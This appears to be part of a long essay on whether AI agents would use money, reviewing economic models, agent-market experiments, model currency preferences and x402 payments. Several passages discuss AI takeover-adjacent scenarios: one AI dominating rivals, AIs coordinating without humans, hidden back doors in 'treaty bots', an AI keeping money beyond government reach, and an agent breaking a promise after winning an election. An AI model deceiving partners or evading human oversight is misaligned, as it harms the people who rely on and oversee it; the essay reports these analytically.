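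Jiang and colleagues found a case in which perfect memory destroys trade altogether. There are three players and two meetings. In the first meeting, player 1 wants a good that player 2 can make, and in the second, player 2 wants one that player 3 can make. Making a good costs *c*, and receiving one is worth *u*. Player 1 starts with a worthless token. Producers don't know which meeting they are in, so a player who accepts the token has an even chance of being player 2, who can spend it, or player 3, who is stuck with it. If others accept the token, accepting it is worth

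½(*u* − *c*) + ½(−*c*) = *u*/2 − *c*

on average, which is positive whenever *u* is more than twice *c*. Now let everyone see all past trades. Player 3 can tell that the game is about to end and refuses the token. Player 2 foresees this and refuses too, so nobody makes anything.

When people played both games in an experiment, money raised average payoffs significantly in the game where producers couldn't tell the meetings apart. In the other game, some players accepted the token at first, but its effect quickly wore off. The set-up is a counterexample to the idea that better records can always replace money, though it is artificial and Kocherlakota's result holds in many other models.

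### Abundance

Others expect AI to make money useless by ending scarcity. In July 2026 Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that money would lose all its usefulness within ten years (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : « L'argent n'aura plus d'importance en 2036 »*). He reasoned that people use money to get things like food, housing, transport and entertainment, so if machines supply all of these almost without limit, there is no point in holding it (Ramesh, 2026, *“Money won't matter in 2036” Elon Musk predicts*). He didn't specify what would replace money. In September he said that it might "not even matter" in an "age of abundance" (Fore, 2026, *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*).

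Musk was talking about human shoppers. He compared the gap between AI and humans to the gap between chimpanzees and a higher intelligence, but he did so to argue that humans would no longer be in charge. His argument about abundance applies to trade among AIs only if abundance would satisfy them too, and they may want very different things.

The Lund University economist Fredrik NG Andersson takes the idea seriously but doubts the date and the conclusion. In Gudmundsson (2026), *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?*, he agrees that money is largely a response to scarcity, and that radically less scarcity would change what it is for. But robots that can build millions of homes can't create unlimited land in central Stockholm, and not everyone who wants a Van Gogh can have one. AI itself needs electricity, metals and semiconductors. The idea reminds Andersson of Karl Marx, who also imagined that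 money and markets would eventually lose their function. Musk has also proposed a "universal high income" that governments would pay to people who no longer work, but people would have little reason to need an income if money didn't matter.

In *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard responds to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had predicted that advanced manufacturing would make money obsolete. Hibbard lists three things that would stay scarce: land on Earth, influence over public policy, and "intelligent matter", meaning matter that can think. He argues that the supply of intelligent matter will be finite, while at least some people will want to add to their own intelligence without limit. This applies at least as well to AIs, because an AI that could think faster or run more copies of itself on additional chips might never have enough compute.

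Hibbard seems right about scarcity, although an AI with modest goals could have all the compute it wanted. But scarcity doesn't by itself create a need for money. Scarce things have to be allocated somehow, and a plan can do that. People who share one bathroom, for example, normally decide who uses it first without bidding for it.

### Prices without money

Economists argued for much of the twentieth century over whether a plan could work for a whole economy. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist planner couldn't compare the costs of different ways of making things. If the state owned all the factories and mines, nobody would buy or sell them, so they would have no market prices. Without prices, the planner couldn't tell whether copper or aluminium was the more economical material for a power line. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that the knowledge a planner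 would need is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users cut back without needing to know why.

These are arguments for prices, and prices don't require money to change hands. Suppose an AI has one spare tonne of copper, which would save 50 megawatt-hours a year in transformers or 80 in motors. The AI should put it in the motors and turn down any other use that saves less than 80. That number serves as a price, although nobody pays it. A planner that could work out such numbers for every good would have a unit of account and no need for a medium of exchange. In Ostroy and Starr's model, by contrast, the traders all know the right prices from the start, but without money or a coordinator they still can't fill all their wants in one round.

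Axtell (2005), in *The Complexity of Exchange*, argues that calculating all market-clearing prices centrally is so demanding that it isn't a plausible picture of any economy. He describes an alternative in which temporary groups of agents trade among themselves. This process is always stable, but different buyers pay different prices and wealth shifts among the traders along the way. A very powerful AI could extend central calculation a long way, and as with barter, it could settle for an approximate answer.

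Hayek's objection to central planning is harder to answer when the agents have their own goals. An AI that runs a mine and wants more power than the mine needs has a reason to exaggerate, and faster computers don't correct false data. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have no reason to lie to each other, but they would still have to send the planner an enormous amount of information, which might be out of date by the time it arrived.

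Communist Romania had money and prices, but neither worked. The Institute of Economic Affairs' essay describes how the state set prices in lei for goods that shops mostly didn't have. With butter rationed to about 100 grams a month, the author's grandmother once traded shoes for cigarettes, the cigarettes for dress fabric, the fabric for rapeseed oil, and the oil for butter. Foreign cigarettes became a parallel currency, and in 1987 two pounds of beef cost about four packs of Kents. Romania's planners had no superintelligence, so this doesn't show that an AI planner would fail. But it suggests that if a planner didn't give AIs with their own goals enough of what they needed, they might start trading on the side and find something to use as money.

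Soviet Russia's attempt to do without money is weaker evidence. Guive Assadi writes in *The case for AI property rights* that between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops and eliminated private trade, and that their 1919 platform promised to take steps toward abolishing money. Economic activity collapsed, and within a few years Lenin retreated from these policies. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and peasants who expect the state to seize their grain have little reason to grow it, whether or not the economy uses money.

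Even agents that one developer has built for a single purpose may work better with a kind of money. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes an artificial marketplace in which AI agents bid virtual money for the chance to act and earn or lose it according to what they contribute. The project's page, *Economy of Minds*, cites Hayek's view of markets as the inspiration and says that ineffective agents go bankrupt and are replaced by new ones. In several tasks, groups of agents with limited abilities outperformed a more powerful AI working alone. This doesn't prove that planning is worse, because the groups were compared with a single AI rather than an ideal planner. But it does make it plausible that a dominant AI would manage its own parts with internal prices and budgets, as some large companies do, though its credits would be worthless to anyone outside.

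### One AI, or several that act as one

The claim that AIs would need no money is strongest if only one AI matters, because it would have nobody to pay. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say it is hard to call whether a single AI will dominate, but they consider it plausible that a breakthrough will let one dominate all its competitors. Assadi agrees that a lone AI would have no coordination problems, but he doubts that one will emerge. In the January 2026 version of his essay, he put the chance of an explosion in AI capabilities driven by software alone at 5 to 10 per cent.

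They also suggest how several AIs could end up behaving like one. The AIs might find a way to fuse their minds, or build a single successor that represents their combined goals. If one AI wanted telescopes and another wanted forests, and they owned 60 and 40 per cent of the world's chips, they could build a successor that devotes 60 per cent of its resources to telescopes and the rest to forests, then hand everything over to it in one enormous barter deal. The successor would then allocate chips and copper by plan, and the two AIs would no longer trade.

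AIs that stayed separate might inspect each other's minds to check that they were honest, or redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy. Among the hundred traders, inspection would reveal hidden wants and expose agents that meant to default, which would make rings of fifty much safer. Yudkowsky and Soares raise these possibilities mainly to argue that AIs could cooperate without including humans, but the possibilities are just as relevant to money.

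Assadi replies that greater rationality doesn't remove the main obstacles to a deal. Bargaining theory identifies two that affect even fully rational parties. The first is private information. The AI that wants telescopes may have a secret stock of chips, or a weapon that works only as long as nobody knows about it, and it can't prove its strength without losing the advantage. The 60–40 split depends on such facts. The second is commitment, because an AI that sincerely agrees today may be unable to bind its future self.

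Reading each other's minds would help AIs with both, but Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Even if an AI handed over all its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, its partner might still be unable to tell what it will do next year. He is most intrigued by the possibility of a "treaty bot", an AI that the parties design together to enforce their agreement. But one side might build in a hidden back door, and a less sophisticated side might not know how to look for it.

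AIs could greatly reduce these difficulties, and Assadi expects them to coordinate better than humans do, but he doesn't think the difficulties will vanish. They seem more likely to persist than to vanish as long as several AIs with different goals exist, because the ability to hide things from inspectors would probably improve alongside the ability to inspect minds. A weaker AI that couldn't examine a stronger one's mind, or check a treaty bot for back doors, would have good reason to ask for payment in something it could spend elsewhere.

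## How today's AI agents trade and pay

Today's AI agents can't see one another's thoughts and have no perfect ledger, so in theory money should be useful to them. It is less clear whether they would invent it themselves. Several research groups have put agents in small economies, some without any money, and recorded what the agents did.

### Economies that start without money

Krishnan and Imas built about the simplest market possible. Each agent starts with its own good and wants a different one. In each of several rounds, an agent takes one action in a fixed format that a program can carry out. An agent succeeds if it gets the good it wants. They describe the agents as "SOTA" (state of the art) but don't name the models.

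At first the agents could only barter. This worked with very few agents, but with 8 to 12 the success rate fell below half. Few agents in such a market have a partner for a direct swap, so most can succeed only by accepting goods they have no use for and trading them away.

Krishnan and Imas then added a central planner with full information, which helped only slightly. Next they let the agents give each other IOUs. A few more trades went through, but the system didn't scale, and no IOU became money. When asked in conversation, the same models could explain that using IOUs as money would be smart.

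Finally, the researchers gave the agents money and an exchange where they could post bids and offers. Every agent got what it wanted. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23, and prices stayed fixed.

The planner's poor result is odd, because a planner could have directly ordered any distribution of goods the exchange reached, and a short program could have found that distribution by tracing rings of agents who each wanted what the next one had. The fault therefore probably lies with the language models, or with how the experiment connected them to the planner, rather than with planning itself. Besides money, the exchange gave the agents a single place to trade and a standard way to quote prices. Although the planner version had a hub without money, the experiment never tested the reverse, so it can't show how helpful money would be to agents that had to find each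 other first. Krishnan and Imas caution that a real exchange would not run so smoothly.

It is hard to draw conclusions about stronger AIs from this experiment. A more capable group might find the rings and need no money, which would support the moneyless claim. Or it might see which IOU everyone would accept and use it as currency, which would support the machine-currency claim. The agents in this experiment did neither. They may also have refused IOUs because they could see that the game would soon end.

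In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), six identical agents, all running on either GPT or DeepSeek models, shared a world for 25 days. Each agent began with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus a little every time it called its model. An agent that ran out of energy was eliminated. Agents could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody told them to trade.

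In a trial world without puzzles, the agents exchanged 83 messages but no energy. With puzzles added, agents made 86 energy transfers across the twelve worlds of the main experiment, though two of those worlds had none. The average transfer was only about 1.6 units. Of the 86 transfers, 34 went to agents that had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 32 of those raised the recipient's balance enough to cover it.

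Across the 24 worlds with puzzles, Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans that the borrower repaid within a day. In some worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the puzzles, so agents also traded votes for work. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, but gave the puzzles to others after winning and later admitted breaking its promise.

None of this produced a new means of payment. The agents could transfer only the energy that Zhang and Shang had supplied, and the researchers report no IOU that passed around the group as Henry's did. But energy was already close to a commodity money. It was useful in itself, easy to divide and wanted by every agent, much like the goods that become money in Menger's account.

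Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which agents could see and transfer their energy balances but could keep working with no energy. Agents made only one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. They still competed for puzzles, which were scarce, and bartered for them even though they had a token they could all count. They made 36 promises of access to puzzles and completed five swaps of a vote for a puzzle.

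That is some evidence against the idea that AI agents will readily turn any available token into money. But it comes from only four worlds. The six agents could also all talk to each other, which makes them more like Fauvelle's neighbours than his strangers. They could remember who had promised what, so they had little need for a token.

Agents that start with money don't necessarily use it much either. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in charge of a simulated version of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices for up to 26 simulated weeks, but the money gradually stopped circulating because they didn't shop. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 of the agents, 96.7 per cent of the money was still unspent 311 steps later. The businesses worked well enough, since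 their revenue rose 4.6-fold when the researchers multiplied tourist demand by twelve.

This may be because an agent gets nothing out of a restaurant meal and, like the zoo chimpanzee, can have money around it but little to buy. It could also be a quirk of particular models, since every outcome Regmi and colleagues measured changed when they replaced the language model behind the agents.

### Asking models which money they want

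Researchers can also ask AI models which money they would use. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* covers 36 models and 28 scenarios about saving, pricing, paying and settling debts. The prompts didn't name any currency or list any options. The institute sorted the 9,072 answers by type of money, and these were the results for the main types:

| Purpose | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Ordinary money | Compute or energy units |
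|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store of value | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Unit of account | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Medium of exchange | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
| All answers | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% | 0.9% |

The institute announced in a March 2026 press release that AI models "overwhelmingly rejected fiat" (ordinary state-issued money). It reached that conclusion by counting stablecoins as an alternative to fiat. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar, so a dollar stablecoin is a claim on dollars. If stablecoins count as human money, human money's share of all the answers rises from about 9 to 42 per cent. For payments, its share rises to 58 per cent, well ahead of Bitcoin.

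Bitcoin's lead as a way to save and the preference for it over ordinary bank money are much harder to explain away. But the institute specialises in Bitcoin policy, so it is not a neutral party, and it concludes from these results that agents will want Bitcoin infrastructure.

It also reports that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more, which should make the no-dollars claim more likely if it were true in general. The institute bases this on Anthropic's models, where the share choosing Bitcoin rose from 41 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 91 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. But the share was only 77 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and 18 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The company that trained a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

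The prompt matters even more. The institute told each model to think of itself as an autonomous economic agent. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) tested how much difference such instructions make by having nine models rank eight assets under different descriptions of the task. The assets were dollar cash, bank deposits, US Treasury bills, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, a share index fund and housing.

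AI models ranked Bitcoin fifth on average when asked which asset was most reliable as money. When they ranked the assets for an autonomous economic agent, they always put Bitcoin in the top three and usually first. Bitcoin did almost as well in a scenario about a financial crisis with capital controls, but came about sixth as a reserve asset.

In both descriptions that favour Bitcoin, a bank may be out of reach. An AI agent has no passport and can't open an account in its own name, but anyone who can generate a cryptographic key can hold Bitcoin. A model that recommends Bitcoin may simply be solving the problem in the prompt. A person told to imagine having no legal identity might well give the same answer and still keep their own savings in a bank.

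Training text probably contributes too, since much of the writing about software that holds its own money comes from cryptocurrency enthusiasts. A prompt about an "autonomous economic agent" may lead a model to write as they do. This is hard to check without access to the training data, and Wu raises shared training only as a plausible reason why related models give similar answers.

The models were responding to more than Bitcoin's name, however. When Wu swapped the listed properties of Bitcoin and Treasury bills, the rankings shifted with the properties. An invented asset called "Bitstone", which had all of Bitcoin's properties, ranked about where Bitcoin did. On the plain question about reliable money, models favoured legal tender, government backing and a long history, which are roughly the textbook criteria.

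Wu also found a feature in Google's open model Gemma 3 that responds to Bitcoin. Strengthening it raised Bitcoin's share of the investment portfolios the model recommended by 5.2 percentage points, and weakening it lowered the share by 4.6. Whoever controls a model can therefore shift its recommendations about money, at least a little. Models' economic choices seem unstable more generally, since *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that they change with how the options are presented.

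In 86 answers, models proposed pricing things in units such as kilowatt-hours or hours of chip time. All 86 came from questions about a unit of account, and no model chose such units for paying or saving. The answers therefore describe at most a measure for prices, though the institute emphasizes them and describes them as models inventing their own currency. People had also proposed energy currencies long before language models existed.

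All these answers are weak evidence of what AIs would use in an economy of their own, because the models didn't have to act on them. No model had to find a seller who would accept Bitcoin or deal with a fall in its price.

### Agents that trade for people

In trials where agents buy and sell for people, designers have generally used dollars. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an AI agent with $100 to spend. The employees explained in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised the employees' belongings on the company's chat system and haggled over them for a week, without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the employees met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic settled up with gift cards.

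One agent looking for a bicycle offered to add Halloween decorations and some paintings to the deal, but eventually agreed to pay $65. Another agent, whose owner had let it spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic now keeps them in its office on the agent's behalf. Of all the purchases in the trial, this came closest to an AI buying something it wanted, but the gift was the owner's idea and the money came from the owner's budget.

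Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which a weaker model traded for some employees. The stronger model sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker one sold the same bicycle for $38. On average, the stronger model got $2.68 more for an item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The employees didn't notice, and rated both models' deals as equally fair. So continuing to share a currency with AIs wouldn't by itself protect people from getting worse deals.

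Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. But according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found that people vary considerably in how well they can instruct an agent to pursue their aims, and that this affects their results.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran a larger market, but only in simulation. Up to 100 customer agents bought Mexican food or building work from 300 business agents, again in dollars. When the researchers showed each customer agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the ideal result.

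The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they had more options. With a hundred search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 44 per cent for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, and by 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave a business a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than making a better offer.

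Even with money, a buyer has to find the right seller. The agents in Krishnan and Imas's exchange didn't have this problem, because all the bids and offers were in one place. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may well search better.

### One payment, step by step

Agents also spend real money outside experiments. Several companies have built payment systems for them. The most widely used is x402, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025, and a foundation with 40 members has managed it since July 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). The name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s to mean "Payment Required" but that hardly anyone had used.

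Suppose a company's agent is researching the copper market and needs a price history that a data seller offers for two cents. Under x402, the purchase might go like this:

1. An employee sets up a digital wallet for the agent and puts some USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in it.
2. The agent asks the seller's server for the file.
3. The server sends back code 402 and the price.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay two cents. Only someone with the wallet's secret key can produce the signature.
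5. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network's fee. Two cents' worth of USDC moves to the seller's wallet, and the server releases the file.

The protocol can let the employee authorise spending by funding the wallet, without anyone approving each payment. But many wallets still require a person to confirm each one, and CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out that this confirmation can cost more than the payment itself.

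Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles permission more formally, using cryptographically signed "mandates" to show that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Google has built x402 into AP2, according to Stellar, a blockchain foundation, so x402 can move the money after a mandate establishes the user's permission.

The agent pays with a stablecoin mainly because the fees are low, not because it or the seller would rather have something other than dollars. A card payment typically carries a fixed fee of about 30 cents, fifteen times the price of the file, while blockchain fees can be a fraction of a cent. USDC circulates much like Henry's IOU, except that the issuer is a company that owes its holders dollars.

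Cards still work well for larger purchases, such as flights. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* predicts that agents will use cards to shop on people's behalf and stablecoins for small payments between programs. Visa has a stake in cards, but the distinction makes sense. Card purchases are also in ordinary currency, and counts of blockchain payments don't include them.

### How much agents pay, and in what currency

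Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains between May 2025 and September 2026, worth about $52.7 million in total, or an average of about 26 cents each. USDC made up 99.6 per cent of the value, and nearly every seller in x402's catalogue asked to be paid in it.

Other counts vary widely. Visa and the data company Artemis counted $15 million in 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, excluding test payments and payments that traders made to themselves. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), the research firm Keyrock put agents' payments at more than $73 million over roughly the same period, with 98.6 per cent in USDC. In October, *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported the most recent figure, a count by the blockchain analysts Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses.

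Most of these payments probably don't involve an AI agent. Anyone can write a simple script that pays through x402, and its payments leave the same record on the blockchain as an agent's. Hodge tried to separate the two kinds of payment, first by removing payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This eliminated about half of the value and left $25.6 million.

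Hodge then applied two tests to identify agents. The looser one counted any payer whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. The stricter one also required the payer to do so for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to buy from more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge admits these estimates could be too low, since an agent that keeps buying the same thing looks like a script.

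He estimates that agents spent about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. For comparison, agents acting for 69 Anthropic employees made deals worth just over $4,000 in a week. The monthly value of x402 payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million the following May, according to Artemis data cited by CryptoSlate.

People fund the agents' wallets, and sellers with bills to pay in dollars decide what to accept, so the near-total dominance of dollar stablecoins doesn't show that agents need them. An agent that wanted to pay for a price history in hours of computing time would find almost no seller willing to accept them. A better test would be a large market in which agents buy from each other and choose what to accept, but these payment records don't describe such a market.

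At least one new token has come out of x402. It was called PING, and it was a meme coin, the kind of cryptocurrency that people buy mostly for fun or as a gamble, rather than a currency for machines. Buyers created new units of PING by making small payments through x402 in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. These purchases accounted for a good part of x402's early activity, according to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members*. Crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, which used Chainalysis's data, reported that activity then cooled as interest in PING faded, though it stayed well above its earlier level.

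For now, a human would probably control any token that an agent launched under its own name. Xu (2026) observes in *The Agent Economy* that everything today's agents do ultimately depends on a person who holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys. Xu wants to give agents wallets that no human controls, so that the agents could earn cryptocurrency for their services and spend it on the computing time and electricity they need to keep running.

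## Why AIs might create a currency, and what could back it

An agent whose wallet no human controls could still hold dollar stablecoins. AIs would create their own currency only if it gave them something dollars don't. People who expect this usually cite four drawbacks of human money, some of which would be much easier to fix than others.

### What is wrong with dollars

The cost and slowness of payments are the easiest to deal with. Xu imagines an agent paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model, a thousandth of a cent for a database record, and a hundred-thousandth of a cent to store a piece of data, perhaps millions of times a second. Card networks can't handle such payments, and blockchains would struggle too if every payment went through separately. Even a fee of a hundredth of a cent would be a thousand times the price of storing the data. The obvious solution is to keep a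 running tab and settle the total now and then. A tab works just as well in dollars, so slow and costly payments are a reason to want better payment systems rather than a different currency.

Agents' lack of legal standing is harder to get around, since a company or trust set up for an agent still leaves human directors or beneficiaries in charge, as Xu points out. But legislators could let AIs hold accounts, or a central bank could issue digital dollars to anyone with a cryptographic key. Agents also can't be sued for breaking a contract. Xu proposes using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold the buyer's payment and release it once the seller proves it has done the work. These programs can hold dollar tokens as easily as any others. They can check only the data they receive, so they would be better at confirming that a computation ran than that a shipment of copper wire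 arrived.

The third complaint is that central banks manage money for human purposes. The Federal Reserve aims for 2 per cent inflation in the prices of things American consumers buy. An AI's largest expense may be compute, whose price can jump while consumer prices barely move. *ClawCoin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a token whose value follows an index of the cost of running popular AI models. In its simulations, the amount of computing an agent could afford on a fixed dollar budget fell by as much as 24.7 per cent as prices changed. The amount fell by 6.8 per cent for an agent that used dollars but adjusted to a private index of compute prices, and by 1.9 per cent for one that used ClawCoin.

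The gap widened when agents hired other agents. In chains of delegation eight steps long, 17.6 per cent of jobs failed with dollars, 10.8 per cent with dollars and private indices, and 3.2 per cent with ClawCoin. Li and colleagues conclude that agents need a shared token tied to compute. But only the ClawCoin version had a program that made all the payments in a chain go through together or not at all. The researchers also didn't test dollars combined with one public index that every agent could read. Some government bonds pay more dollars when consumer prices rise, and a contract between AIs could likewise pay more when compute prices rise. So the results are better evidence for a shared measure of compute costs than for a new currency.

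The last of the four complaints is that a government can freeze, seize and tax money. It could promise never to freeze an AI's balance, but it would be most tempted to break that promise when the AI did something alarming, which is when the AI would most need its money. A digital version of banknotes that nobody could freeze would solve this, but the government would have to give up a power over AIs that it might badly want. This complaint seems to deserve the most weight of the four, because fixing it would remove what makes the money useful to its issuer.

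Even so, switching currencies would give an AI only limited protection, because a government that can seize the AI's data centre doesn't need to freeze its savings. The complaint also matters only to an AI whose aims humans might want to block. An agent that buys office supplies for its employer, for example, has no reason to keep money out of the government's reach.

### Spending compute itself

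Compute is the most obvious candidate for a machine currency, because every AI needs it. CME Group, which runs the world's largest derivatives exchanges, uses the title *The new currency for the AI economy* for a page advertising futures contracts on the price of renting AI chips. These contracts pay out in dollars rather than compute.

If compute itself were money, a chip maker might pay a power generator for electricity with an hour on its machines. The generator could use the hour or pass it on to a copper mine that wanted it. This would work only if the mine knew what it was getting, and chip-hours vary. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out separate contracts for two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer, faster B200, each covering 730 hours, or about a month. Two chips of the same model can also differ in usefulness depending on their memory,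 their location and the speed of their network connection to other chips.

Even the price of an hour on one model of chip is hard to pin down. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Part of this gap is ordinary haggling, since most sellers ask for more than they get. But a trader offered an "H100 hour" as payment would still need to know which provider it came from to judge its value.

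Compute is easy to divide if traders exchange computing time rather than chips. It is also awkward to transfer. Li and colleagues note that customers who prepay for AI models generally can't transfer their balances to another customer or spend them with another provider.

As a unit of account, compute has the opposite fault to the dollar, because its value is steady for an AI that buys only compute but unsteady for everyone else. Suppose better chips and software halve the cost of a standard computation every year, while copper stays equally hard to mine. The price of copper in computations would double every year. A mining company that lent a thousand computations would get back the same number a year later, but they would buy only half as much copper.

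Compute is worst as a store of value. Journalist Yang Chen (杨宸) points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, a Chinese-language article on the planned futures, that nobody can store computing power like oil or gold. If a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of computing is lost. An AI could save chips instead, but chips wear out, and newer ones make them obsolete. Their rental price can still rise for a while when demand exceeds supply, so hoarding them is sometimes profitable. But that makes chips a speculative investment, not a safe way for an AI to save for next month's electricity bill.

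### Promises of compute

Many of these problems shrink if AIs trade promises of compute. In the 2000s, Kenyans without bank accounts began sending one another prepaid phone minutes as money. A phone network, like a data centre, can't store unused capacity. People could still save the minutes and pass them on, because each was the phone company's promise to connect a call later.

A start-up called Computable already sells something similar. Buyers get hours on H100 chips in particular calendar weeks, which they can use or sell back (*Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need*, 2026). A customer can buy an hour in July for use in January. But buyers pay in dollars, and an hour is worthless once its week ends, so these claims resemble theatre tickets more than banknotes.

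A true compute currency would need notes without a date, but the issuer might be unable to redeem many of them at once. A data centre with 1,000 chips, for example, can supply 24,000 chip-hours a day. It might issue 100,000 notes, each good for one chip-hour at any time. If holders redeem half the notes on the same day, the data centre will need more than two days to serve them, even if it turns away all its other customers. A vault with enough gold could pay everyone the same day. The data centre could keep spare chips idle for such a rush, but it would lose their output on every other day. Holders would be most likely to redeem their notes together during a shortage of compute.

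ClawCoin avoids the queue because holders redeem it for reserve assets, not computing time. The amount they get follows the index of model costs, so the reserves have to grow whenever compute becomes more expensive. When Li and colleagues simulated a long rise in the index with too little money coming in to top up the reserves, the system's automatic pause took effect. Their security analysis leaves out the possibility that regulators shut down the firms holding the reserves. That risk would matter a great deal to an AI that wanted a currency beyond the reach of human governments.

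Firms that sell compute could also manipulate an index, because they set the prices that go into it. In a test with five vendors, one posted a price 50 per cent too high, which raised an index based on the average price by 11.8 per cent but one based on the median by only 1.9 per cent. Using the median would not protect the index if most of the vendors colluded, and the vendors might be AIs that own data centres.

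Humans could create a compute-backed currency for AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that communities might give their AI agents local currencies tied to shared compute, partly so that everyone's agents get a fair share of it. The agents would spend the currency, but people would still decide how much to issue and who gets it.

### Energy, scarce tokens and credit

Energy is a more uniform measure than compute. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whatever the year, and better chips don't make it obsolete. But its value varies with time and place. A kilowatt-hour in Norway can't run a data centre in Texas, and on sunny or windy days some electricity markets have so much power that the price falls below zero. Batteries can store energy, but they are expensive and lose some of it. Fuel is easier to store, and a claim on a tonne of uranium might hold its value for years.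 Energy therefore seems a better unit of account than compute, but only a slightly better means of payment.

Bitcoin needs no warehouse. Its software caps the supply at 21 million coins, and nobody can spend or freeze a coin without controlling its key or the network. The Bitcoin Policy Institute reported that AI models that chose Bitcoin for long-term saving often mentioned its fixed supply and its independence from institutions. But when Wu asked models which assets were most reliable as money, a fixed supply tended to count against an asset. Those models also ranked Bitcoin higher as a medium of exchange than as a store of value, the reverse of the institute's result. Because these results conflict, models' stated opinions don't help much in choosing between the candidates.

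A fixed supply could be a serious problem in a fast-growing economy. If AIs doubled their output every year and the same number of coins changed hands at the same rate, prices would halve each year. A coin left in a wallet would buy twice as much a year later, which would give its owner a strong reason not to spend it. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues show in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* that an object won't circulate as money if it is so costly to hold that nobody accepts it, or if its return is so high that nobody parts with it. Chip time risks being too costly to hold, while a scarce token in a booming machine economy risks being too valuable to spend.

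Cryptocurrencies so far have mostly attracted savers and speculators. Mayer and Bofinger studied 101 of them between 2016 and 2022 and found that those without a peg competed mainly as speculative stores of value. Competition was much weaker among means of exchange, where a currency's existing users give it a bigger advantage. If AIs adopted Bitcoin, they would also have to get most of their coins from current owners, who would become rich. Starting a new token would avoid this, but nobody would yet have a reason to accept it.

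The last candidate is pure credit, on a shared ledger like Kocherlakota's. Rupert and colleagues analyse a simple version in which everyone produces for anyone who wants their good, and falls back on barter as soon as anyone refuses. Let *u* be the value of receiving a good, *c* the cost of making one, *y* the chance that a seller also wants what the buyer makes, and *r* the rate at which a trader discounts the future. Traders keep their side of the bargain if

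*c* ≤ (1 − *y*)(*u* − *c*)/*r*.

The left side is what a trader saves by refusing once, and the right side is what it loses when credit collapses. A more patient trader has a smaller *r*, which makes the condition easier to meet. AIs that trade many times a second should meet it easily, because their next chance to buy comes soon. Credit also works better than money in this model, because a trader that has run out of money can still get goods on credit.

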